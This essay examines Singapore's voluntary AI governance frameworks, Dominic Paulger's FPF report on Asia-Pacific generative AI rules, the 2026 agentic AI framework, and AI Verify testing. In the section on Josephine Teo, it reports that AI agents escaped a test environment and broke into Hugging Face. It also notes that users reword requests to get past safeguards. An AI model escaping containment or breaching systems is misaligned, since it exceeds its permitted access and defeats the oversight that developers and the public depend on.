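# Dominic Paulger on Singapore's AI Governance Frameworks and Personal Data Guidance

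## Paulger's report and where it places Singapore

Dominic Paulger is Deputy Director for Asia-Pacific at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit that studies privacy and data policy. His main published account of Singapore's AI governance is in a May 2024 report on five Asia-Pacific jurisdictions. The report covers generative AI, which produces text, images or other content in response to a user's instructions. Singapore had no general AI statute at the time. The government published voluntary guidance for companies and relied on laws not specific to AI for enforcement.

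Most of that guidance comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media and leads on AI governance. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), which is part of IMDA, enforces the Personal Data Protection Act 2012 (PDPA), Singapore's general law on personal data. The same organisation therefore writes the voluntary AI frameworks and enforces data protection law.

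Paulger came to AI from data protection. His staff page, Future of Privacy Forum's *Dominic Paulger*, lists a law degree from Singapore Management University and research at the Asian Business Law Institute, where he contributed to a study of cross-border transfers of personal data in Asia. Before joining the Forum, he worked on Amazon Web Services' public policy team, developing advocacy positions and materials to educate policymakers. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' profile, IAPP's *Dominic Paulger*, lists three notable publications: a 2022 comparison of the legal grounds for processing personal data in 14 jurisdictions, a 2023 summary of rules on cross-border transfers, and the 2024 report. The 2024 report reflects his background in data protection, which takes up 14 of its 18 pages on existing law.

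### How FPF made the report

*Navigating Governance Frameworks for Generative AI Systems in the Asia-Pacific* (Paulger, 2024) compares Australia, China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. FPF began the research in April 2023 and sought outside views at two roundtables that year, one in Singapore in July, organised jointly with the PDPC, and one online in October to reach a wider group. Both ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not attribute it to anyone.

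According to *FPF at Singapore PDP Week 2023*, by Pang, Guañuna and colleagues, more than 80 people attended the July event. Paulger opened with a presentation on the region's preference for "soft law", or guidance without legal force. Seven invited speakers then started the discussion. Three came from Microsoft, Google and Meta, two from the data protection authorities of Singapore and the Philippines, one from a law firm and one from a university. Participants generally favoured an incremental approach over new binding rules, with companies working out how to apply existing principles to generative AI. They also wanted policymakers to treat computing hardware, models and applications as separate layers with separate problems, a point Paulger repeated in the report.

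The PDPC helped to run an event that informed the report's description of work by the PDPC's own organisation, which raises a question about the report's independence. Josh Lee Kok Thong, who heads FPF's Asia-Pacific office and reviewed the text, had earlier managed Singapore's AI governance policies at the PDPC, according to his biography in Future of Privacy Forum's *Report Launch* (2024). South Korea's science ministry and data protection authority supported the launch in Seoul on 23 May 2024, so Singapore's was not the only government involved in the project. The PDPC also supported a workshop in July 2024 where Paulger presented his findings and an IMDA manager presented Singapore's newly finished framework for generative AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Singapore’s PDP Week 2024*.

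These ties matter little for Paulger's summaries of official documents, which anyone can check against the originals, but they matter more for his judgments. He calls Singapore's process proactive and inclusive and expects it to inform robust governance, but he does not say how he would measure inclusiveness or robustness. He is about as favorable to Australia, whose approach he calls balanced. A smaller problem is that, under the Chatham House Rule, readers cannot tell whether a roundtable suggestion came from a regulator or from a company it supervises.

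Paulger covers private organisations that develop or deploy AI, under laws and guidelines that apply to every kind of business. He leaves out sectoral rules such as those for finance and healthcare, the duties of public bodies, intellectual property, competition, labour, and environmental, social and governance risks. The report therefore covers only part of a Singapore bank's or hospital's obligations, and none of a ministry's. The omission of intellectual property weakens a report on generative AI, since copyright in training data is an open policy question in Singapore's draft framework.

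### Five jurisdictions compared

The jurisdictions compared differ mainly in whether their AI rules are legally binding. Australia, Japan and Singapore favoured consultation and voluntary guidance. China had enacted two sets of binding regulations in 2023, one on synthetic media such as deepfakes and one on generative AI services. South Korea combined the two approaches. Its science ministry was drafting a comprehensive AI law while its data protection authority issued guidance and took enforcement action.

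The three governments in the voluntary group took different approaches. Australia relied on expert reports and domestic consultation, with several agencies involved. Japan focused on international agreement, using its 2023 G7 presidency. Singapore brought together local and foreign companies, researchers and officials to design its own framework, and built accompanying tools for testing AI systems.

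Singapore's generative AI framework was still a proposal when Paulger wrote, and Paulger groups it with the Australian government's consultation papers as broadly drafted ideas that businesses were not necessarily expected to adopt. Japan and South Korea had gone further, with specific recommendations for companies. Japan's draft guidelines for business also clearly separated the duties of developers, deployers and users, which Singapore's proposal did to a lesser extent. China's regulations placed most duties on "service providers" without distinguishing those who build a model from those who deploy it.

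All five governments nonetheless recognised the same five risks:

- **Factual inaccuracy.** A language model predicts likely words and has no built-in way to check them against the world.
- **Lack of transparency.** Without knowing how a system works or what data went into it, people struggle to assign liability or seek redress.
- **Inappropriate use of personal data.** Developers may train models on data scraped from the internet, and a model can reproduce pieces of it.
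- **Malicious use.** Users can reword a forbidden request to get round a system's safeguards, for fraud, malware or disinformation.
- **Bias and discrimination.** Training data may carry old stereotypes, or contain too little about some groups.

Paulger finds that all five wanted organisations to adopt internal policies for AI governance and risk, and to publish documentation about their systems. At least four also recommended impact assessments, data quality checks, privacy programmes, security testing and labels for AI-generated content, though he later describes the call for labelling as unanimous. Many of these measures overlap with the G7's 2023 Hiroshima Process framework, which he takes as a sign that the region could align with international practice. But the overlap is general, and governments that all recommend impact assessments can still disagree about who must carry them out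 and what happens to a company that does not.

### Voluntary guidance on top of binding law

Existing law limits what companies in Singapore can do with generative AI, though a reader could miss this from the comparison alone. Paulger describes, in effect, two layers of rules. Companies may follow, adapt or ignore the AI frameworks, but they must obey laws that Parliament or the courts made without generative AI in mind.

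He gives data protection law the largest role in the lower layer because it covers any processing of personal data, a dedicated authority enforces it, and developers commonly train models on personal data. For other laws, he provides a table that matches ten kinds of harm with statutes in each jurisdiction. The main entries in the Singapore column are as follows.

| Possible harm | Singapore law that may apply |
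|---|---|
| False or misleading output | Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act; Defamation Act; contract and tort |
| Misplaced reliance on output | Contract and tort; professional regulation |
| Physical, economic or psychological harm | Penal Code; Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act; Online Criminal Harms Act 2023 |
| Biased or discriminatory content | Penal Code; Protection from Harassment Act 2014; Maintenance of Religious Harmony Act |
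| Disinformation | Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019; Defamation Act; Penal Code |
| Bullying and harassment | Protection from Harassment Act 2014; Online Safety Code; Penal Code |
| Fraud and phishing | Penal Code; Computer Misuse Act 1993; Online Criminal Harms Act 2023 |
| Malware | Computer Misuse Act 1993 and a 2017 amendment |
| Abusive material | Online Safety Code; Online Criminal Harms Act 2023; PDPA |
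| Content unsuitable for children | Online Safety Code; Online Criminal Harms Act 2023 |

If a shop's chatbot describes a refund policy that does not exist and a customer relies on it, the customer could bring a claim under consumer protection law, contract or misrepresentation without needing an AI law. The shop's compliance with a voluntary framework would not by itself defeat the claim. Similarly, the 2019 law on online falsehoods may apply to a person who uses an image generator to support a false story online, just as it would if they used ordinary editing software.

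Paulger presents the table only as a snapshot of laws that may be relevant, and does not analyse whether each statute would apply to the developer, the deployer or the user. Coverage is uneven. For discriminatory content, the table lists four Australian statutes, on race, sex, disability and age, while for Singapore it lists criminal law, harassment law and a statute on religious harmony. These Singapore laws would give little help to someone whom a biased system had disadvantaged because of age or disability.

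### The argument about diverging rules

Paulger worries most about fragmentation. Within one jurisdiction, several laws and guidelines may cover the same AI system, and they can overlap or contradict one another. Governments with different priorities also write different rules, so a company working throughout the region must meet each set of requirements, which makes compliance more complicated and expensive. The expense may discourage investment and slow the adoption of useful technology. People may also have stronger or weaker protection for their personal data depending on where they live.

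He is reasoning about what may happen and gives no figures. The reasoning is weak for voluntary guidance, since a company that finds Singapore's framework inconvenient can ignore it. In 2024 the costs had to come mostly from China's regulations and from differences in general law. The evidence for those costs is firmer. Paulger cites earlier FPF research showing that the legal grounds for processing personal data vary so much across the region that multinational firms would probably build their compliance around individual consent, the one ground most of the laws share. Consent is hard to obtain for a developer that trains a model on millions of web pages and has no contact with the people named in them.

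Paulger recommends that governments design their rules to work with leading international frameworks and take definitions of terms such as "foundation model" from bodies like the OECD and the International Organization for Standardization. He also recommends that regulators within each country coordinate and explain how existing law applies to generative AI. By May 2024, only the Japanese and South Korean data protection authorities had issued guidance on that question, and Paulger calls their guidance preliminary.

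Alignment would lower costs, but it would not determine how strict the common rules should be. Five governments could agree on weak standards that give all their citizens equally little protection.

### New laws in South Korea and Japan

FPF's website now carries a version of the report with "2025 Update" in its file name, and Future of Privacy Forum's *New Report Examines Generative AI Governance Frameworks Across the Asia-Pacific Region* (2024) has an April 2025 revision date. The update changed nothing of substance on Singapore. The cover still gives May 2024 and Paulger's old title of Policy Manager, and the Singapore passages match the original appendix that Future of Privacy Forum (2024) released. The report still describes Singapore's generative AI framework as a proposal, although the government published the final version on 30 May 2024, a week after the Seoul launch, as Clyde &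 Co's *Singapore’s Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) notes. The South Korean chapter still describes limited progress towards an AI law.

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Framework Act on 26 December 2024. Paulger's colleagues at the Future of Privacy Forum, with contributions from him, set out the main duties in *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. Since 22 January 2026, companies offering "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare and energy have had to manage risks, keep records and ensure human oversight. Providers of generative AI must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label its output. Fines can reach 30 million won, about US$21,000. Paulger's colleagues also note that the science ministry administers the Act, while the data protection authority continues to supervise AI through privacy law. This is the domestic fragmentation that Paulger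 had described. Singapore avoids that particular division because the PDPC is part of IMDA.

Japan's Parliament followed with its AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. In *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, Paulger explains that the Act contains no penalties. Businesses must only "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures, though officials may be able to name companies publicly after serious infringements. He compares the Act with the laws of South Korea and the European Union and finds three distinct models, which together create a "complex compliance matrix" for companies in the region. In his reading, the three are broadly similar in what they treat as responsible AI but differ in the legal means they use. He adds that companies might move development to places with lighter rules, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage, though data, computing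 power and skilled staff also affect such decisions.

The divergence Paulger forecast has thus occurred, but its cost is harder to establish. He expects Japan's Act to impose a minimal burden in the short term. Critics disagree about whether South Korea's law is too heavy or too light. In *Regulations Risk AI Framework Act’s Strengths and Global Best Practice Potential* (2025), the technology policy think tank ITIF objects to the law's blunt provisions and overly broad definitions. The civil-society network APC published a critique that treats the Act as part of a global race to the bottom. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* describes the Act as largely an empty shell and argues that meaningful oversight will have to come from privacy law. If that is right, Paulger's lower layer remains the more important one even in a country with an AI statute.

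Japan no longer relies on guidance alone, as Singapore does. Its new statute is still closer to Singapore's approach than to Europe's. Some of the coordination that Paulger asked for has come through agreements between regulators. The PDPC renewed a memorandum with Australia's privacy regulator in December 2023, according to PDPC's *Signs MOU with Mexico and renews MOU with Australia* (2023), and DPEX Network's *A Recap of Singapore’s First Data Festival* (2026) reports a new memorandum of cooperation with Japan's data protection authority in July 2026. These agreements help authorities work together on personal data, but a company selling the same AI product in Singapore, Tokyo and Seoul still faces three sets of rules.

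## The voluntary model frameworks

Singapore's AI-specific rules consist mainly of three voluntary frameworks. The government issued the first, on AI that makes predictions, in 2019 and revised it in 2020. It added a second, on generative AI, in 2024 and a third, on AI agents that carry out tasks with little supervision, in January 2026. The later frameworks add to the earlier ones without replacing them.

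### The 2020 framework

IMDA and the PDPC wrote the Model AI Governance Framework for organisations that deploy AI in their business. Its two principles are that decisions involving AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI systems should put human well-being and safety first. The second edition groups the practices for applying these principles into four parts.

The first part covers internal governance. A company decides who is responsible for each AI system, from senior management to the staff who operate it, and includes AI in its existing risk controls. Staff also need enough training to interpret a system's output and notice when the system goes wrong.

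In the second part, the company decides how closely people should be involved in the system's decisions. With a human "in the loop", the software only advises, as when a doctor considers a suggested diagnosis before deciding. With a human "over the loop", a person supervises and can step in, as when a driver ignores a navigation system's route. With humans "out of the loop", the system acts alone. The company chooses among these by estimating how likely and how severe harm would be.

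The framework gives the example of an online shop that wants to automate its food recommendations, using each customer's browsing and purchase history. The possible harm is that customers see products they do not want. How often this happens depends on how good the model is, but the severity is low because customers can ignore a recommendation. The shop can therefore leave humans out of the loop, provided that it regularly reviews that decision.

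That result depends on how the shop defines harm. If the shop also considered a customer with a nut allergy who trusts its recommendations, it would rate the harm as more severe and need a stronger safeguard under the same method. The framework lets the company define harm, and the company also pays for any human supervision it adds. Companies should also consider whether a harm can be reversed and whether human review is practical. In safety-critical systems, a person should be able to take control, or the system should be able to shut down safely.

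The third part, operations management, covers data and models. Companies should know where their data came from, check it for errors and bias, and test models on data that wasn't used to train them. They should also keep records that make it possible to trace how a model reached a decision. The fourth part covers communication with stakeholders. Companies should tell people when they use AI, explain in plain language how it affects them, and give them a way to ask questions or request a review of a decision.

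Two companion documents appeared with the second edition. The Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations, written with the World Economic Forum, turns the framework into questions that a company answers about itself, with suggested practices beside them. Companies do not have to submit their answers to anyone. The Compendium of Use Cases describes how organisations applied the framework. DBS Bank, for example, explained how it governs a model that helps sort alerts about possible money laundering. The cases show that a large bank can follow the practices, but the organisations volunteered, and their accounts cannot show how many others adopted them.

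### What changed with generative AI

The 2020 framework assumes that a company can inspect its own data and model. But a company that offers a chatbot has usually built it on someone else's model, which was trained on data the company has never seen.

In June 2023, IMDA published a discussion paper on this problem jointly with the AI Verify Foundation and Aicadium, an AI company founded by the state investor Temasek. IMDA had set up the foundation that month as a not-for-profit body to develop testing tools with industry. The paper covered six areas: accountability, data, model development and deployment, assurance and evaluation, safety and alignment research, and the use of generative AI for the public good. The January 2024 proposal expanded these to nine "dimensions". The final version, the AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*, sets them out as follows.

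| Dimension | Main proposals | Separate area in 2023 paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Divide responsibility according to how much each party controls | Yes |
| Data | Clarify how privacy law applies; discuss copyright; build trusted datasets | Yes |
| Trusted development and deployment | Adopt common safety practices, disclosure and evaluation | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Set up channels for reporting weaknesses and serious failures | No |
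| Testing and assurance | Develop independent testing with common methods | Yes |
| Security | Adapt existing security practice to attacks on AI models | No |
| Content provenance | Use watermarks and secure records of where content came from | No |
| Safety and alignment research | Fund work on keeping models in line with human intentions | Yes |
| AI for public good | Widen access, train workers and improve public services | Yes |

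Paulger observes that the first framework guides individual organisations, while the second also addresses policymakers, researchers and the public. The table supports this, since it includes tasks no single company could do, such as accrediting independent testers and coordinating research between countries.

The broad drafting Paulger noted is easiest to see on copyright. The AI Verify Foundation sets out the positions of copyright owners, who want payment and a right to opt out, and of those who argue that training does not infringe copyright. It then asks policymakers to foster dialogue, but does not tell developers what to do with copyrighted books.

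The final text keeps the nine dimensions of the proposal that Paulger summarised. Its newer references include the PDPC's 1 March guidelines on personal data in AI systems and a May OECD paper on defining AI incidents. The larger difference is that the consultation draft became finished government guidance. The proposals stayed general, with phrases such as "worth considering" and "could be considered", so Paulger's description fits the final text too.

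### Shared responsibility

The accountability proposals are modeled on the division of responsibility in cloud computing. A cloud provider secures its servers, the customer secures the software it runs on them, and a published list sets out each party's duties. The AI Verify Foundation wants a similar division for AI, in which each party takes the precautions within its control.

If a bank rents access to a closed model for its customer chatbot, it can test and filter the answers but cannot retrain the model, so responsibility for the model's underlying behaviour would fall mainly on the developer. If the bank downloads an open-weights model, whose trained parameters are public, it has more control and would take on more responsibility. It should also get the model from a reputable platform to reduce the risk that someone has tampered with it.

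A division of responsibility agreed in advance will not cover every harm, so the framework offers several fallbacks. Developers can promise to cover certain losses, as Adobe, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had already begun to do for copyright claims against their customers. Governments can update liability law to make damage easier to prove. The framework cites two European Union directives, one on AI liability, which the European Commission has since abandoned, and one on defective products, which became law in 2024. No-fault insurance could also pay injured people regardless of who caused the harm.

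The framework asks model developers to lead in dividing responsibility because they know their models best. Developers also have a commercial interest in leaving as much responsibility as possible to deployers. The accountability chapter has no procedure for settling disagreements between the two, and says only that the details "will need to be worked out gradually".

### Disclosure and incident reporting

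Standardised disclosure is meant to work like the label on a food packet. Under the 2024 framework, a developer would describe seven things:

- the types of training data and how it processed them
- the computing infrastructure used for training
- the results of its evaluations
- its safety measures
- known risks and limitations
- the model's intended use
- how it uses and protects users' data

If every developer reported the same items, deployers could compare models before choosing one. The AI Verify Foundation accepts that companies may withhold details to protect trade secrets or to avoid helping attackers. It also wants governments to receive more information about high-risk models, but leaves policymakers to set the threshold for high risk.

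IMDA developed the idea for consumers in its July 2026 *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*. It asks companies that offer chatbots to the public to publish an "info card", which it compares to a medicine label. The card covers what the chatbot can and cannot do, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data, and how to report a problem. IMDA encourages at least one concrete statement on each topic. A warning that the chatbot makes factual errors and that users should check important answers would count, but a general assurance such as "We take safety seriously" would not.

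The card gives the deployer the main responsibility for informing users, which is more definite than anything in the 2024 framework. The public can also hold a company to what its card says, and a false statement on it might breach consumer protection law. But the company still chooses which risks to mention. IMDA acknowledges that clear information about generative AI applications "is hard to come by today", two years after the 2024 framework called for standard disclosure.

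The 2024 framework separates flaws found before they cause harm from failures that have already happened. Software companies often invite outside researchers to look for security flaws, and typically have 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public. AI developers could do the same for safety flaws. After a failure, the company would tell those affected and, if the case is serious enough, the government and the public. The framework does not define "serious enough", but it cites as one reference point the EU's AI Act, which gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident.

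Singapore has since promoted this idea internationally. In September 2026, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, called for countries to agree on reporting incidents and sharing information (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). The next month, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne, 2026, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*).

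### The 2026 framework for AI agents

An AI agent can update a customer database or make a payment, so its mistakes may take effect before anyone reviews them. IMDA released its framework for agents at the World Economic Forum on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), which oversees IMDA, announced the release in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

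IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from how freely it decides what to do. An agent that can only read one database and must follow a fixed procedure scores low on both, while one that controls a whole computer and uses its own judgment scores high. Under the framework, companies should weigh these factors, along with whether the agent's actions can be reversed, before deploying it. They can then reduce the risk by restricting its access to tools, data and outside systems.

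The framework's second area, human accountability, refines the three options of 2020. In the strictest arrangement, a person approves every action. A looser one requires approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and a still looser one only at critical steps, such as payments above a set amount. In the loosest, the agent works alone and the company may audit its actions afterwards. IMDA concedes that constant human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale.

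It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has worked well before. A reviewer who approves everything provides little protection, so the May revision suggests that companies monitor how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take to respond. This improves on the 2020 framework because it gives companies a way to check whether their human oversight works.

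The remaining areas are technical controls and user responsibility. Companies should test agents before release, introduce them gradually and keep monitoring them. Users should know what an agent can do and what data it can reach, and employees may need training to keep the skills to do the work themselves. The revision also adds coverage of risks that arise when several agents interact.

### Arguments for and against voluntary guidance

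The government mainly argues that binding rules would be premature. In February 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok, the MP Cai Yinzhou asked whether IMDA would mandate content filters and watermarks. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing. In July, MDDI (2026) added that guidelines give regulators useful feedback for later policy, even if they "may not be for compliance at the outset".

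Guidance is also quick to change. IMDA revised its agent framework four months after publishing it, which would be fast for a statute. The chatbot guidelines add the argument that deployers know their own products and users best. In the speech that Lee reports, Tan said that countries need common ground on evaluation, safeguards and incident reporting, but do not all have to regulate the same way.

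Companies have welcomed the approach. DBS praised IMDA's "pragmatic approach" to chatbot transparency, according to the newspaper Tabla. April Chin, co-chief executive of the AI testing company Resaro, said in the government's launch announcement that the agent framework "fills a critical gap in policy guidance". Both companies have an interest because DBS would have to comply with any binding rule and Resaro sells the kind of testing that the framework encourages.

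Members of Parliament have questioned the voluntary approach without committing themselves to a position. In May 2026, Sylvia Lim of the opposition Workers' Party asked how the government would ensure accountability for AI agents without explicit disclosure requirements, and what would lead it to turn the framework into enforceable standards. MDDI (2026) described the voluntary measures and promised to keep monitoring, but did not say what would prompt such a change. In August, Cai, of the governing party, asked what standard of care applies to companies that deploy autonomous systems. MDDI (2026) answered that they should have clear oversight and controls in proportion to the risk. This answer does not specify what a company legally owes its customers, so an injured customer must still rely on general law.

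The July reply gives the fullest account of when Singapore would regulate. MDDI said it considers how a company deploys the technology, what harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm. It gave the new workplace fairness law as an example of existing protection, since employers must follow it whether or not they use AI. It also cited a law against manipulated images and recordings of election candidates, which Parliament passed because existing measures were inadequate. The government is willing to legislate against a specific harm, but its three considerations set no threshold, so nobody outside government could use them to predict the next law.

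The frameworks contain some support for the critics. The AI Verify Foundation expects that watermarks and similar technical solutions "will likely have to be complemented by enforcement mechanisms". Voluntary guidance also constrains only those willing to follow it, which excludes anyone who sets out to cause harm.

There is little evidence of how widely companies use the frameworks. Google, Meta, DBS, OCBC Bank, Singapore Airlines and the health technology agency Synapxe plan to introduce info cards within 12 months, according to The Straits Times. The revised agent framework includes case studies from 15 companies and public agencies, among them Tencent, PwC and Workday. These are mostly large organisations with compliance staff and reputations to protect. Neither list shows what share of companies in Singapore follow the frameworks, or whether those that do cause less harm. Without that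 information, the government cannot easily apply its own test of whether existing measures are effective.

### What Josephine Teo proposed in September 2026

Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, compared AI with civil aviation in a LinkedIn post on 17 September 2026. Two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the software platform Hugging Face. Five days before the post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI companies to slow down.

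Teo wrote that air passengers expect to arrive safely because of "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations", covering everything from manufacturing aircraft to managing airspace. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she added. She also said safeguards for advanced AI were still taking shape and needed more research and testing. *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (AsiaOne, 2026) and *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) both report the post at length, and neither mentions a bill, a new regulator or a date.

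The headlines are therefore somewhat stronger than what she said. For now, Teo committed Singapore to developing ways to test AI, improving its ability to evaluate advanced models, and giving organisations practical guidance. She named the model frameworks as part of that work. Nine days earlier, MDDI (2026) had told the MP Cassandra Lee that the chatbot guidelines were a "voluntary baseline" and referred her to the considerations set out in July.

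Still, the comparison matters because an airline cannot choose which safety rules to follow. A similar system for AI would need binding standards and someone to enforce them, so Singapore would have to stop relying on voluntary guidance for at least some uses. It could hardly build one alone, since foreign companies develop most of the advanced models its people use.

Singapore's most ambitious proposal has therefore been international. On 26 September, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan proposed a United Nations framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He argued that it was too late to ask for a pause and that countries should create institutions to set safeguards and standards.

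At home, officials have begun to use firmer language about AI without changing the government's instruments. On 2 October Teo called for "clear limits on what AI can do" and said AI developers' own safeguards against misuse were insufficient (Chee, 2026, *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*). For agents, she pointed companies to IMDA's voluntary framework. Four days later, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was considering further measures. In November Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state, told Parliament that Singapore was working with industry, regulators and international partners on safeguards and standards for agents (AsiaOne, 2026, *Who answers for AI agents?*).

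## Testing AI systems through AI Verify

The model frameworks ask companies to test their AI systems and keep records of how they work. AI Verify is the government's tool for doing both. It consists of a checklist of governance practices, called the testing framework, and open-source software that runs tests and compiles a report. IMDA and the PDPC launched it in May 2022 for companies to try out. They designed the software for systems that make predictions or sort cases into categories. Tests for chatbots and AI agents came later.

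Paulger mentions AI Verify only briefly. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) gives a fuller account in its 2023 explainer, *AI Verify*, which appears on Josh Lee Kok Thong's FPF author page.

### How a company completes an assessment

AI Verify covers eleven principles taken from international guidelines. The original version checked eight of them.

| Principle | What the company should be able to show | Original method |
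|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People affected know about the AI system, its purpose and its limits | Documents |
| Explainability | Which factors led to a decision | Software and documents |
| Repeatability | The company or an outsider can reproduce the results | Documents |
| Safety | The company has identified and reduced known risks | Documents |
| Security | The system can withstand cyberattacks | Not yet checked |
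| Robustness | The system still works when it receives unexpected input | Software and documents |
| Fairness | The system does not discriminate unintentionally | Software and documents |
| Data governance | The company knows the source and quality of its data | Not yet checked |
| Accountability | Managers properly oversee the system | Documents |
| Human agency and oversight | People can still make decisions and take control | Documents |
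| Inclusive growth and well-being | The system benefits society and the environment | Not yet checked |

The company installs the software on its own computers. It supplies the model and test data with known correct answers, and specifies sensitive attributes such as gender. The model and data never leave the company. The software combines testing programs that were already public, including SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction.

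For the documentary checks, the company works through the list in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. Each item consists of an outcome, a process for achieving it and the evidence required. One transparency item, for example, requires a policy on what to tell consumers about the system, and the evidence is the policy document. The company answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can add an explanation.

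The software then produces a summary report with the test results and a list of which documents exist. The company decides who sees the report. The framework encourages sharing it with users and relevant authorities, but the assessment is voluntary and the company doesn't have to file anything with IMDA.

An update in May 2025 extended the framework to generative AI, and all eleven principles now have checks. The web version of AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists 106 checks, apparently only those for generative AI. Of these, 17 are for safety and one is for explainability.

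### How AI Verify checks fairness

Suppose a bank wants to check whether its loan model treats men and women equally. It compares the model's decisions on past loans with how those loans turned out. The bank must first choose a measure of fairness, and the choice can determine the result.

Say the test data covers 1,000 men, of whom 500 repaid, and 1,000 women, of whom 600 repaid. The model would approve 500 people in each group, so the approval rates are equal. But if it approves 450 of the men who repaid and 480 of the women who repaid, it wrongly rejects 10% of those men and 20% of those women. The model is then fair if the bank compares approval rates, but not if it compares wrongful rejections. AI Verify includes a decision tree to help the bank choose a measure, but the bank makes the final decision.

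The documentary checks concern how the bank reached that choice. It should have a written strategy for selecting fairness measures, and a record of which attributes it treats as sensitive and which groups may be at a disadvantage. Where feasible, it should consult the people affected, such as older people or people with disabilities, about what fairness means to them. Other checks cover whether the training data represents the system's users, and whether the bank monitors fairness after launch. For a conventional model, one of the framework's ten fairness checks is a software test and the other nine are documentary.

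The software test is different for generative AI because open-ended answers can't be compared with a single correct one. The company prepares questions that could prompt toxic or harmful statements about particular groups, and has testers try to provoke such output, a method called red-teaming. Its own product and risk staff then decide whether the scores are acceptable.

### The limits of a completed report

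AI Verify has no pass mark, and AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) explains that the tool does not define ethical standards. The bank in the example could record a large gap between men and women and still complete its assessment. Future of Privacy Forum adds that using AI Verify does not guarantee that a system is safe, ethical or free from bias. IMDA intended to add thresholds as testing matured, but under the fairness section of the updated framework, the company still decides which scores are acceptable.

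Checking documents also establishes less than running a test. It can confirm that the bank has a fairness strategy, but not that the strategy is good. The company also normally runs the tests itself, so it chooses both the data and the measure. An outside auditor could repeat the work, and the Foundation lists auditors among the intended users, but the framework does not require an outside audit. A customer who reads a report therefore learns what the company chose to examine and what it found, which is still more than most companies disclose.

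### The AI Verify Foundation and its members

AI Verify's code became public when Josephine Teo launched the AI Verify Foundation in June 2023. Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023) describes the aim as drawing on open-source developers around the world. The Foundation is a subsidiary of IMDA, so it is not independent of the regulator. Its early partners included Aicadium, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce. The Foundation's *What's next?* later reported 200 member organisations.

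Some of these companies sell the kinds of system that the tools test. Teo justified their involvement by saying that the government could not do the work alone and that companies had expertise to contribute, according to Tech for Good Institute's *AI Verify Foundation*. Companies do have the models, the data and the experience of seeing systems fail. Anyone can also inspect open-source code, so a weak test would be hard to hide.

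Industry could more easily influence which harms the tests cover. The AI Verify Foundation names twelve organisations that IMDA consulted on the testing framework, including Amazon Web Services, DBS, Google, Meta and Singapore Airlines. The list is not exhaustive, but it includes no consumer group or trade union. The conflict of interest is limited for now, because companies gain little from an easy test that nobody has to pass. It would become serious if the government made the tests compulsory or set pass marks.

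### Adding tests for generative AI

Paulger noted in May 2024 that AI Verify did not apply to generative AI, including the large language models behind chatbots. The Foundation's 2023 primer confirms this. The software worked only on models that learn from examples with known answers.

He also describes two early steps towards filling the gap, both from October 2023. IMDA and the Foundation opened a "sandbox" for companies to work on ways to evaluate generative AI, and IMDA published a draft catalogue of existing tests. Paulger calls the sandbox regulatory, which usually implies a temporary relaxation of rules, but the sandbox's aims in Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* concern test methods, including methods for neglected areas such as human resources and security.

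The catalogue sorted tests into five categories: general abilities, abilities in fields such as law and medicine, safety and trustworthiness, extreme risks, and undesirable uses. It also identified gaps, including a shortage of tests for specific contexts and for the most advanced models. Finally, it recommended that developers test every language model for five attributes before release:

- **Bias**
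- **Factuality**
- **Toxicity**, meaning the tendency to generate offensive or harmful text
- **Robustness**
- **Data governance**

The first four concern how a model behaves, which testers can observe by giving it prompts. Data governance mostly concerns how the developer obtained and handled data, so testers also need documentary evidence.

The AI Verify Foundation later released Project Moonshot, open-source software for testing language models and the applications that companies build on them. The Foundation says companies can use it before and after an application is released. The 2025 update then added generative AI to the testing framework, so Paulger's observation was correct when he made it but is now out of date.

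IMDA also wrote a "starter kit" of voluntary guidance on testing applications that use language models. The 2025 consultation draft covered four risks. The January 2026 version covers five, which AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* lists as inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. These are close to the five attributes of 2023, although data leakage is narrower than data governance and easier to test. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* also offers guidance on deciding which scores are good enough, which the original AI Verify left open.

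### Mappings to foreign frameworks

The government has tried to address the fragmentation Paulger describes by making AI Verify useful to companies that work under several countries' frameworks. In October 2023, IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a "crosswalk" that matches each item in AI Verify with related items in NIST's framework for managing AI risk. A company that has completed one framework can reuse much of the work for the other.

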